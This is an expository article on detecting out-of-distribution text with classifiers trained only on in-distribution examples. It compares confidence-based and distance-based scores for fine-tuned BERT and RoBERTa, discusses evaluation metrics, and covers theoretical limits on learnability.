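# Detecting out-of-distribution text with classifiers trained only on in-distribution examples

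## Recognising unfamiliar text without examples of it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different source than a model's training data. It is useful for systems such as a bank's chat assistant, which uses a text classifier to assign each message one of a fixed list of intents, such as reporting a lost card, checking a balance or disputing a charge. If a customer asks for a poem about autumn, the classifier has no output for "none of these", so it assigns the request to a listed intent, such as changing an address, and the assistant asks for a postcode.

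*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) starts with the example of a dialogue system whose developers can cover only finitely many intents, although users can type anything. Most classifiers are nonetheless built on the closed-world assumption that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data.

Some methods, the best known of which are called outlier exposure, also train the classifier on a collection of off-topic messages. However, nobody can gather a representative sample of everything a customer might type instead of a banking question. RBC Borealis' tutorial *Out-of-distribution II* reports that classifiers built directly to separate outliers from real examples work poorly, because the collected outliers do not span the space of possible ones. Lang and colleagues point out that a small collection also biases the detector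 towards the kinds of outliers in it. Much of the research therefore addresses the harder problem of detecting unfamiliar text when developers have labelled in-distribution (ID) examples and nothing else.

Related problems had long been known by names such as anomaly detection and open-set recognition. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the name "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). That paper also set the pattern for most later experiments, in which researchers train a classifier on one dataset, then mix in texts or images from another and check whether some number computed from the classifier can be used to separate the two.

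### From text to embedding to class

Most of the text classifiers in this literature are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a series of vectors, one for each word or word fragment, and recomputes them layer by layer so that each vector depends on the rest of the text. Training has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a huge body of unlabelled text, for example by predicting hidden words. BERT and RoBERTa, the two models used most often in these experiments, are pretrained transformers that anyone can download. In fine-tuning, developers attach a small layer, the classification head, and continue training the whole network on labelled examples of their own task.

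The head reads a single vector, the embedding of the text. Usually this is the last-layer vector of a special token that stands at the start of every input. For m classes the head computes m numbers called logits, f₁ to fₘ, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp fⱼ / (exp f₁ + … + exp fₘ)

These probabilities sum to one for any input, so the classifier must divide the full 100% among lost cards, balances and disputed charges even for the poem request.

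"In-distribution" refers only to the fine-tuning data. RoBERTa's pretraining text almost certainly included poems and requests for them, but a poem request is still out-of-distribution for a classifier fine-tuned only on banking messages. A detector can therefore use what RoBERTa learned about such text in pretraining.

Detection is a different problem from OOD generalisation, which means classifying an unusual input correctly. Suppose the bank fine-tuned its classifier on tidy sentences and a customer writes "atm ate my card lol". Generalisation succeeds if the classifier puts the message under lost cards, while detection succeeds if the system flags the message as unlike the training messages, whether or not it could have classified it. Hendrycks and Gimpel also separate detection from error prediction, which means guessing which inputs a classifier will get wrong. A classifier can mislabel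 an ordinary banking question, but an OOD detector should not flag that question.

### Kinds of shift

Text can be unfamiliar because of what it asks or how it is written. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the classifier's classes, as when a customer asks how to open a pension and no class covers pensions. In a background shift, which some papers call non-semantic shift, the input belongs to a known class but differs in domain, style or length, as when a customer pastes a three-page formal letter about a lost card into a chat window. Cross-task shift describes a way of building a test in which the OOD texts come from a dataset made for another task, such as film reviews given to the bank's classifier. The classes, vocabulary and text length then usually all change at once.

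Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, formalise the distinction between background and semantic shift. They assume that any representation of a text splits into background features, which do not depend on the label, and semantic features, which correlate strongly with it. They name a shift after the features that change. Their example of a background shift is from IMDB film reviews to GoodReads book reviews, where "best" and "beautifully" indicate praise in both but much of the remaining vocabulary changes. They acknowledge that both kinds of feature can change at once in real data, and they label a pair of datasets by the more prominent change. The labels therefore depend on judgement, and two pairs with the same label may differ a lot in difficulty.

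*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes that last point about covariate shift, a close relative of background shift in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. It also leaves out label shift, where only the proportions of the classes change. If the bank suffers a data breach, half of its messages may suddenly concern lost cards, but no individual message is unusual, so a detector that examines one message at a time cannot detect the shift.

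Researchers disagree on whether a detector should reject inputs with a background shift. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, hold that the classifier can accept such inputs because the right answer is among its classes. They count an input as OOD only if its true label is missing from the training labels. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, argue that rejecting these inputs is the cautious policy where mistakes are costly, because accuracy tends to drop significantly on them.

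SST-2 and IMDB are both collections of film reviews labelled positive or negative. SST-2 contains short excerpts, and IMDB contains long amateur reviews. Zhou and colleagues state that neither is OOD to the other, but Chen and colleagues use this pair to test OOD detection. If a detector fine-tuned on SST-2 flagged every IMDB review, Chen and colleagues' test would count all the flags as correct, but they would all be false alarms under Zhou and colleagues' definition. Neither definition seems wrong. The better choice for a given system depends on how much accuracy the classifier loses on the shifted text and how harmful a rejection is compared with an error.

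### Four scores

A detector computes an OOD score for each input and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold. Many papers instead report a confidence score, which is low for unfamiliar inputs. The formulas are easier to compare if a higher score always means a less familiar input.

The oldest of the four scores starts from the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class:

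MSP score = 1 − maxⱼ pⱼ

Scoring an input by its top softmax probability uses the ID data only to train the classifier. The hope is that the classifier will spread its probability more evenly over the classes when an input is unlike anything in its training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that this is unreliable. Softmax uses the exponential function, which grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities, so an even spread is rare. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top class received an average probability of 91%. They argued that the score can still rank inputs because the top probability, though it may be much too high for unfamiliar inputs, tends to be lower than it is for familiar ones.

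Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to work with the logits before softmax normalises them:

Energy score = −log(exp f₁ + … + exp fₘ)

The energy score of Liu and colleagues also needs only the trained classifier. With its temperature parameter set to 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the largest logit plus the energy. Familiar inputs tend to have a high largest logit and a low energy, which partly cancel in the sum, so MSP loses information that the energy keeps. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of everyday objects and two pictures, one in-distribution and the other a photograph of a house number. The top probabilities are nearly the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

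The other two scores bypass the head and use the embedding z. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis distance for this purpose:

Mahalanobis score = minⱼ (z − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μⱼ)

Here μⱼ is the mean embedding of the ID examples of class j, and S is a covariance matrix shared by all classes, computed from how far each ID embedding lies from its class mean. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where ID texts vary little. The formula gives the squared distance, which ranks inputs in the same order as the distance itself. The score needs labelled ID embeddings to compute the means, and enough of them to estimate S and invert it. Zhou and colleagues instead use a pseudo-inverse, which exists even when S has no inverse. Their printed formula also starts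 with a minus sign that contradicts their rule that higher scores mean OOD, so using it as printed would reverse the ranking.

Beyond this formula, the full method of Lee and colleagues perturbs the input slightly and combines distances from several layers. In their main results, they tuned these additions on a validation set containing 1,000 OOD images for each test, or on adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the classifier. The plain distance requires none of this, so whether "the Mahalanobis method" works without OOD examples depends on which version someone ran.

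Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, objected to the shape that the Mahalanobis distance presupposes. It treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, an ellipsoid that thins out evenly from its centre, and when they applied a statistical test of normality to the embeddings of an image classifier, the embeddings failed it. Their alternative is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour (kNN):

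kNN score = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

The vector u is the embedding scaled to length 1, and u₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest of the stored ID embeddings, scaled in the same way. The method uses no class means or covariance, and it doesn't need labels after fine-tuning. However, the system must keep an embedding for every ID example and search through them for each new input, though modern search software does this in milliseconds. The method also requires choosing k. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and settled on 50 for an image task with ten classes and 200 for one with a hundred. They also found that nearest-neighbour distance performs poorly on the unscaled embeddings of a standard classifier.

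### A threshold from familiar examples

The developers need a threshold to turn scores into decisions, and they can set it using only familiar inputs. They set aside, say, 1,000 banking messages that they did not use for fine-tuning, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and take the 950th as the threshold. The system then flags any message that scores higher. It will wrongly flag about 5% of familiar messages, provided that future customers write as the earlier ones did. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the same method for kNN distances and lets the user choose the tolerated false-alarm rate.

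Messages from the fine-tuning set would be a poor choice for setting the threshold. Fine-tuning has already fitted the network to them, so they tend to look more typical than new messages from the same customers, and the threshold would come out too low. The procedure also fixes only the false-alarm rate. The number of unfamiliar inputs that score above the threshold depends on what those inputs are like, and the developers by assumption have no data about them.

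### A worked example in two dimensions

The scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same input. Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates and there are two equally common classes. Each class has a Gaussian distribution with identity covariance, one centred on (2, 0) and the other on (−2, 0). A new input has the embedding (2, 5).

Its squared distance is 5² = 25 from the first mean and 4² + 5² = 41 from the second. The density of a Gaussian falls off as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the mean, so the first class is exp((41 − 25)/2) = exp(8) ≈ 2,981 times as likely as the second. The probability of the first class is therefore 2,981/2,982 ≈ 0.9997, and the MSP score is about 0.0003.

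For a round two-dimensional Gaussian, the probability that a member of a class lies at a squared distance greater than t from its centre is exp(−t/2). Setting this to 5% gives t = −2 ln 0.05, or about 5.99, as the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The new input has a squared distance of 25 from the centre of the first class, and fewer than four in a million members of that class lie that far out. Its distance therefore indicates that it almost certainly does not belong, even though the classifier gives its answer a probability close to 1.

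The conflict arises from the vertical coordinate. Both classes are centred at height 0, so height does not help tell them apart and drops out of the probabilities. The point (2, 0), the centre of the first class, gets the same 0.9997. Lee and colleagues rely on the general form of this fact. If all classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the quadratic term zᵀS⁻¹z is identical for every class and cancels, leaving a softmax over linear logits. They take this as a reason to expect Gaussian classes inside a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian classes, as the normality test of Sun and colleagues showed.

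The energy score does no better here than MSP. The simplest head that produces these probabilities has logits 2a and −2a, where a is the horizontal coordinate, and its energy is about −4.0 at both (2, 5) and (2, 0). Liu and colleagues argue that energy follows the density of the inputs, and that training lowers it for familiar data. But adding the same amount to both logits changes the energy but not the probabilities, so the classification loss does not determine the energy. Whether energy helps on a real network has to be tested.

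kNN distance can also fail in this toy case. Scaling embeddings to length 1 keeps only their direction, and the strange input at (2, 5) lies in the same direction as a familiar input at (0.4, 1), whose squared distance from the first mean is 3.56, well inside the cut-off. The strange input would therefore have close neighbours after scaling. The two-dimensional example exaggerates this risk, since real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates and far more directions in which to differ. Still, each score discards some information, and it will miss an unfamiliar input that differs from familiar ones only in that information.

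### Measuring a detector

To evaluate a detector, researchers need OOD inputs after all, but only for the test. Two measures dominate.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly drawn OOD input a higher OOD score than a randomly drawn ID input. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. The curve plots the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts at every threshold, so AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest reading 90% and above as excellent and 80% to 90% as good, but call this scale debatable.

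FAR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Many papers call this metric FPR95.

FAR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues tested their object classifier on photographs of house numbers, the energy score did better than MSP on FAR95 (36% against 48%) but slightly worse on AUROC (91% against 92%). FAR95 measures performance at one threshold and AUROC measures it across all thresholds, so FAR95 matters more to someone who plans to run a detector at the 95% setting.

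Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. AUROC compares one OOD input with one ID input, as if the two were equally common, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is not ideal when one is much more common than the other. They therefore also report a measure based on precision, the share of inputs flagged as OOD that really are OOD.

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 10,000 messages, of which 1% are OOD, and its detector has a FAR95 of 34%. Chen and colleagues measured about the same FAR95 on average, with a respectable AUROC of 89%, when they used the Mahalanobis distance in a fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect unseen classes.

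| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar messages | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Unfamiliar messages | 66 | 34 | 100 |
| All messages | 561 | 9,439 | 10,000 |

The detector catches two thirds of the unfamiliar messages, but only 66 of its 561 alarms (about 12%) are correct. If a member of staff takes over the conversation after each alarm, seven out of eight of those conversations will be ordinary banking questions that the assistant could have dealt with. If 10% of the messages were unfamiliar instead of 1%, 59% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

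A better score would not help much at this threshold. Even with a FAR95 of zero, the detector would raise 100 correct alarms and the same 495 false ones, so 17% would be right. The false alarms come from accepting only 95% of familiar messages, so the bank has to move the threshold. For half the alarms to be right while the detector still catches 66 unfamiliar messages, it could raise only 66 false alarms among 9,900 familiar messages. It would have to accept 99.3% of the familiar messages, and FAR95 does not measure how many poems get through at that setting.

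## What in-distribution examples alone can and cannot settle

The developers can use the 1,000 banking messages they set aside to choose a threshold for a score, but not to choose the score itself. Even if they scored messages by counting vowels or assigning random numbers, setting the threshold at the 950th value would still produce about 5% false alarms.

Even exact knowledge of the ID distribution would not determine which score to use. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) illustrates this with a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Infinitely many regions hold 95% of its probability, and a detector could use any of them and flag everything outside it. The table compares three such rules by the share of OOD inputs they catch. The first two OOD sources are Gaussians with variance 1, and the third is a Gaussian with a standard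 deviation of 0.02.

| Rule (each flags 5% of ID inputs) | OOD centred on 2 | OOD centred on −2 | OOD packed around 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag above 1.645 | 64% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Flag below −1.96 or above 1.96 | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| Flag between −0.063 and 0.063 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 99.8% |

Each rule is the best of the three in one column, but the developers cannot tell from the ID Gaussian which column they are in. If they knew the density q of the OOD inputs as well as the ID density p, they could choose. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the rule that catches the most OOD inputs at a given false-alarm rate flags those with the largest ratio q(x)/p(x). For the source centred on 2, this ratio is exp(2x − 2), which grows with x, so no rule with 5% false alarms can catch more than the 64% in the first row.

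### Low density as an added assumption

One-class classification means learning to separate two classes from examples of only one. Engineers use it to monitor machines such as helicopter gearboxes, because they have many recordings of healthy gearboxes and few or none of failing ones. Some methods fit the smallest sphere around the examples, while others estimate the examples' density and assume that anomalies lie where the density is low. The low-density assumption selects the second rule in the table, since the Gaussian's density is lowest in its two tails.

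Flagging low-density inputs is the best rule when unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space, because q is then constant and the ratio q/p is largest where p is smallest. But defining "evenly" requires a way to measure the size of a region (a reference measure). For a single numerical feature, the usual choice is length, which depends on the coordinates.

Suppose each message has one feature X, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no message is less likely than another. A colleague records Y = X² instead. Y is at most y exactly when X is at most √y, which has probability √y, and differentiating gives the density of Y:

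p(y) = 1 / (2√y)

This density is 5 at y = 0.01 and only 0.5 at y = 1, so the colleague now has a ranking. The 5% of messages with the lowest density, which the colleague would flag, are those with Y above 0.9025, or equivalently X above 0.95. Someone who recorded (1 − X)² would instead flag the messages with X below 0.05. All three recordings contain the same information about every message.

An invertible change of coordinates f divides the density at x by the factor by which f stretches volume there. Le Lan and Dinh use this to prove that the choice of coordinates can produce any ranking of inputs by density. For any density that is positive everywhere on a convex space, and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates after which the density at each point equals its score. In two or more dimensions, such a change can also swap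 the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution the same. Knowing that the embeddings form a perfect Gaussian would therefore not determine which inputs are anomalous.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that practitioners rarely choose such contrived coordinates. They also note that their construction does not apply directly to discrete inputs such as text, although arbitrary choices, such as how to split words into fragments, can have a similar effect. But text embeddings are continuous, and training sets their coordinates without anyone deciding what should count as unusual. Some scores also depend on the coordinates more than others. Multiplying one coordinate of every embedding by 100 leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, because the covariance matrix changes to match, but that coordinate would then dominate the kNN distance. A nonlinear change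 to the coordinates can alter both distances.

Le Lan and Dinh consider the ratio of the ID density to an explicit background density more promising. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, developers must specify the background density, which is a guess about where anomalies lie.

### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked which assumptions would be enough. In their formal setting, an algorithm receives n labelled examples from an ID distribution with K classes. It returns a classifier h with K + 1 outputs, the last of which means OOD. If a fraction α of the inputs in use is OOD, the risk of h is

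R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in is the expected loss on ID inputs and R_out the expected loss on OOD inputs. A domain pairs an ID distribution with an OOD distribution, and the domain space contains every domain that the algorithm might face. The hypothesis space H contains the classifiers it can return. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected risk comes within ε(n) of the lowest risk in H for every domain in the space, where ε(n) is a single sequence that shrinks to zero as n grows. The algorithm does not know α, so it has to succeed for every value below 1.

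If the two distributions overlap, no algorithm trained only on in-distribution examples can achieve the lowest possible risk for every α. Suppose that "I need help with my account" makes up 20% of the bank's messages and also 20% of the messages that customers of an online shop send to the bank by mistake, and that all other messages are easy to tell apart. Accepting the sentence gives a risk of 0.2α, and flagging it gives 0.2(1 − α). The lowest achievable risk is the smaller of the two, which rises from 0 to 0.1 at α = ½ and then falls back to 0 at α = 1. The bank's messages contain no information about α, so an algorithm trained only on them must return the same rule whatever α is. That rule has a fixed R_in and R_out, so its risk is a straight line in α. To match the lowest achievable risk at both ends, the line would have to be zero throughout, but the lowest achievable risk is above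 zero everywhere in between.

Fang and colleagues call the requirement that the lowest risk be a straight line the linear condition:

inf R_α(h) = (1 − α) inf R_in(h) + α inf R_out(h) for every α from 0 up to 1

The infimum (inf) is the lowest value that classifiers in H can reach or approach. By Theorem 3, detection is not learnable if the domain space contains a domain with overlap for which inf R_in and inf R_out are both zero. The two zeros may come from different classifiers, as they do in the example with "accept the sentence" and "flag the sentence". It follows (Theorem 4) that in the space of all domains, detection is not learnable for any H that can divide inputs into ID and OOD in more than one way.

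"Not learnable" means only that no algorithm can approach the best possible risk for every α. The rule that accepts the ambiguous sentence still catches 80% of the shop's messages. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) assumes that α is known in advance and notes that detection can then be learnable despite overlap. Fang and colleagues conjecture that some cases with overlap are also learnable when there are several ID classes. Changing the metric does not seem to make the general case learnable, though. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) covers both risk and AUROC, and concludes that an algorithm that works in all scenarios might not exist.

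Detection can remain unlearnable even when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap. By Theorem 5, it is not learnable in the space of all domains without overlap if each input is flagged by at least one classifier in H, there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier in H can accept, and the division into ID and OOD has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers can divide in every possible way, and in ordinary supervised learning a finite value normally guarantees learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri extended the impossibility to any hypothesis space, and to algorithms that may draw as many examples as each domain requires. They also proved that no algorithm has an expected risk below α(1 − α) in all such domains. With 10% OOD inputs, that bound is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error of a system that accepts everything.

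The positive results restrict the domains further. One of them, Theorem 10, covers fully connected networks and detectors that apply a threshold to MSP or energy. Provided that confusing two ID classes is penalised no more than wrongly flagging an ID input, a suitable architecture makes detection learnable for disjoint distributions if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text meets this condition, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and a limit of 512 fragments per text allow about 10^2406 possible texts. But an algorithm could obtain the guarantee by memorising the texts in its training set and flagging all others, which works only once it has seen nearly everything customers write, so the guarantee doesn't help a bank with a few thousand examples.

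By Theorem 8, if the input space is bounded and there are finitely many possible ID distributions, detection is learnable exactly when H satisfies a compatibility condition. The condition is that, for each ID distribution, a single classifier in H can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest R_in and the lowest R_out, whichever of the possible OOD distributions accompanies it. A hypothesis space containing only the three rules in the table would fail, since no rule is close to the best against all three sources.

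Theorem 9 assumes that an even mixture of ID and OOD inputs has a density between 1/b and b relative to a fixed, finite measure. This prevents an OOD source from concentrating in a tiny region that the detector misjudges. The hypothesis class H must also contain an error-free classifier for every domain, without being too rich. The fixed measure is the kind of reference measure that one-class classification needs, and the theorem has to assume it because ID data cannot supply it.

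The most intuitive guarantee assumes that every OOD input lies further than τ from every ID input. An algorithm can then draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept only what falls inside. It will never accept an OOD input, and with more examples the balls cover more of the ID region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works, though the number of examples needed depends on the domain unless the ID region has a known maximum diameter. Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for kNN detection when the input space is closed and bounded and the ID classes are learnable. But developers have to know τ, which depends on inputs they have not seen. They may also need an enormous number of examples. In 768 dimensions, the size of the smaller BERT model's embeddings, covering a ball of radius 2τ takes at least 2^768 balls of radius τ. Real embeddings probably occupy a much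 thinner region that fewer balls could cover, but that is a further assumption.

### The "wrong questions" objection

The theorems apply to any algorithm. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the methods people use in practice don't measure whether an input comes from another distribution. A confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which ID label to assign, and a distance score measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data.

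A classifier can be uncertain about the label of a familiar input and confident about the label of an unfamiliar one. "Someone used my card after I lost it" fits both lost cards and disputed charges, so a good classifier should be uncertain about it even though it is an ordinary message. Li and colleagues found the same problem with photographs that show objects from several known classes. Confidence scores separated these from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Collecting more ID data can worsen detection for methods that measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, because this uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data while unfamiliar inputs remain.

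Their experiment on text used BART, another pretrained transformer, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Confidence scores had a FAR95 above 95% on SNLI and above 92% on QNLI, two other sentence-pair datasets. Random scores would give 95%. SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so it is a background shift, and its inputs are not OOD under the definition of Zhou and colleagues. The high FAR95 on SNLI may therefore not be a failure, because the classifier may be right about the inputs it is confident on.

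Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, and detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 54%. Larger networks often had useful features, but the detector had no way to identify them. Using the OOD data to select the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

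They call error irreducible if it remains even for a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features. That seems too strong, since a nonlinear detector might separate features that a linear one cannot. The dependence on the OOD dataset is harder to dispute, and it agrees with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Li and colleagues use the Gaussians centred on 0 and 2 to show that a worse model of the ID data can be a better detector. As the modelled mean moves further left of its true value of 0, the score becomes more like the first rule in the table.

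Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, mostly agrees in a later response, the preprint *Decodable but Not Detectable*. He also finds a gap between detectors fitted to ID data and a classifier trained on OOD examples, but adds that some reported failures have a simpler cause. In one test on scanned documents, memos were supposed to be OOD but had been left in the training data, and his detector scored an AUROC of 33%. After he removed the memos and retrained the model, the detector scored 91%.

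### What pretraining adds

A network may not learn a distinction that its training classes don't require, as with the classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. BERT and RoBERTa differ because only their fine-tuning is restricted to ID examples. Representing subject and style helps a network predict hidden words in poems, pension guides and formal letters, so pretraining can teach it these distinctions even if a bank's classifier never needs them.

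Pretraining determines the space in which distances are measured, and so supplies an assumption that the ID examples lack. When we measure distance between RoBERTa embeddings, we assume that the differences that helped to predict words are also the ones that make a message unfamiliar to the bank. If that holds, poem requests may lie far from all banking messages, as the distance guarantee requires. Garov and Chaudhuri list the representation space of a suitably trained network among the places where such separation generally occurs. The impossibility theorems still hold, but they concern domain spaces that include OOD distributions arranged to defeat any detector, and customers don't choose their questions to defeat a detector.

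Pretrained embeddings do not guarantee successful detection. "My card still hasn't arrived" could come from a customer of the bank or of a greeting-card shop, and no embedding can separate two identical sentences. Pretraining also does not use the bank's list of intents, so a change of style might move an embedding further than a change from a listed intent to an unlisted one. Fine-tuning may then suppress differences that are not needed to tell the listed intents apart. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally improves detection, but even with an image model pretrained on internet-scale data, they found a large gap between the best method and a classifier with access to OOD examples.

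In Balachandran's corrected tests, the Mahalanobis distance with a pretrained document model detected four held-out document types with AUROCs between 86% and 94%. But with RoBERTa fine-tuned on newsgroup posts, every detector fitted only to ID data scored between 51% and 60% on a held-out group about Macintosh hardware. A linear classifier trained with examples of that group reached 88% using measurements of how the embedding changes when parts of the network are switched off. Those measurements did distinguish the Macintosh posts, but the detectors could not learn from the ID examples alone which differences mattered.

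## Prediction confidence in fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a simple baseline that better methods should beat. Their text experiments predate BERT and used very small models. In one, they trained a linear classifier on IMDB film reviews, using averaged 50-dimensional word vectors, and its MSP separated those reviews from reviews of other products with an AUROC of 95%. MSP did less well when the unfamiliar texts were more like the training texts. They trained a similar classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups, and MSP detected posts on the other five with an AUROC of only 75%.

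### Why a softmax can be confident about unfamiliar text

The classification head computes each logit by multiplying the embedding z by a weight vector wⱼ for the class. Leaving out a constant that tends to be small, this is

fⱼ = wⱼ · z = ‖wⱼ‖ ‖z‖ cos θⱼ

where θⱼ is the angle between the two vectors. Making z longer multiplies every logit by the same factor, which widens the gaps between them. With two classes, the top probability is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the gap between the logits, so a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Nothing in this formula lowers the confidence as an embedding moves away from the training examples. If it moves past the lost-card messages, on the side away from the other classes, the probability of "lost card" goes up.

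Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of networks becomes overconfident on such inputs. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks built from it divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on the logits grow at different rates, and the top probability approaches 1. Softmax alone does not cause this, since Hein and colleagues also show that a network whose logits shrink toward zero with distance from the training examples gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far away.

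The theorem about scaling inputs to ReLU networks does not cover BERT, which uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and rescales its vectors in every layer. A user also cannot multiply a sentence by a thousand, because BERT's input is a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) argues that the geometric picture is too pessimistic about deep networks in general. It treats a trained network as a filter for the features that distinguish its classes. An input without those features tends to get an embedding that is shorter than usual or points in an unusual direction, and either change usually lowers the top probability. In one test, the researchers trained a network on handwritten digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns that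 received the highest confidence all contained traces of digits.

If this is right, MSP measures how little evidence an input contains for any known class. MSP may well flag a request for a poem about autumn, since it contains little evidence for any banking intent. But "Write me a poem about losing my bank card" contains a lot of such evidence, and its embedding may land among those of real lost-card messages. Pearce and colleagues call this feature overlap, and no score that uses only the final embedding can correct it.

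To estimate how much feature overlap matters, Pearce and colleagues compared two scores on image classifiers. The first was the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is similar to MSP but takes all the classes into account. The second was a density fitted to the final-layer embeddings. Across five standard datasets, the entropy averaged an AUROC of 88.4% and the density 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to unfamiliar embeddings in regions of high confidence and to ambiguous training examples, which make low confidence normal for some familiar inputs. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to a perfect score to feature overlap, assuming their density estimate is accurate. With a pretrained network, the density score reached almost 100%, but those tests used different datasets, such as satellite images and flowers, so part of the improvement may come from easier comparisons.

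Fine-tuning may itself add some overconfidence. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), a BERT classifier was more accurate than a convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups but overconfident on both familiar and unfamiliar text, which the paper attributes to BERT's excess of parameters. On three other tasks, however, Desai and Durrett (2020) found in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* that BERT and RoBERTa were well calibrated on familiar data, and that their calibration errors on shifted data were as much as 3.5 times lower than those of earlier models.

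A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Detection only requires the model to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy for overconfidence, divides all the logits by the same positive number. In a two-class model, this changes the probabilities but not how the inputs rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. Good calibration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for BERT to detect unfamiliar inputs well.

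### Eleven classifiers of film reviews

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested the ranking directly. They trained eleven classifiers to label the short film reviews in SST-2 as positive or negative, and used MSP to separate SST-2 test reviews from five other sources:

- posts from 20 Newsgroups
- English image descriptions from Multi30K
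- English sentences from WMT16, a translation dataset
- sentence pairs from RTE and from SNLI, two datasets for textual entailment

Seven of the classifiers were older designs. The simplest was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. The other six combined ready-made word vectors from word2vec or GloVe by averaging them, reading them in sequence with an LSTM, or applying filters to short runs of words with a convolutional network. The remaining four classifiers were pretrained transformers: BERT in two sizes, the large version of RoBERTa, and DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT.

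Hendrycks and colleagues report a measure they call FAR95, which reverses the usual roles of ID and OOD text. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then measure the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags. Random scores give 95% under either definition, but a real detector's results can differ a lot between the two. Developers without OOD examples could not set this threshold. The table gives these false-alarm rates in per cent, with the mean AUROC in the last column.

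| Classifier | 20 News­groups | Multi30K | RTE | SNLI | WMT16 | Mean | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
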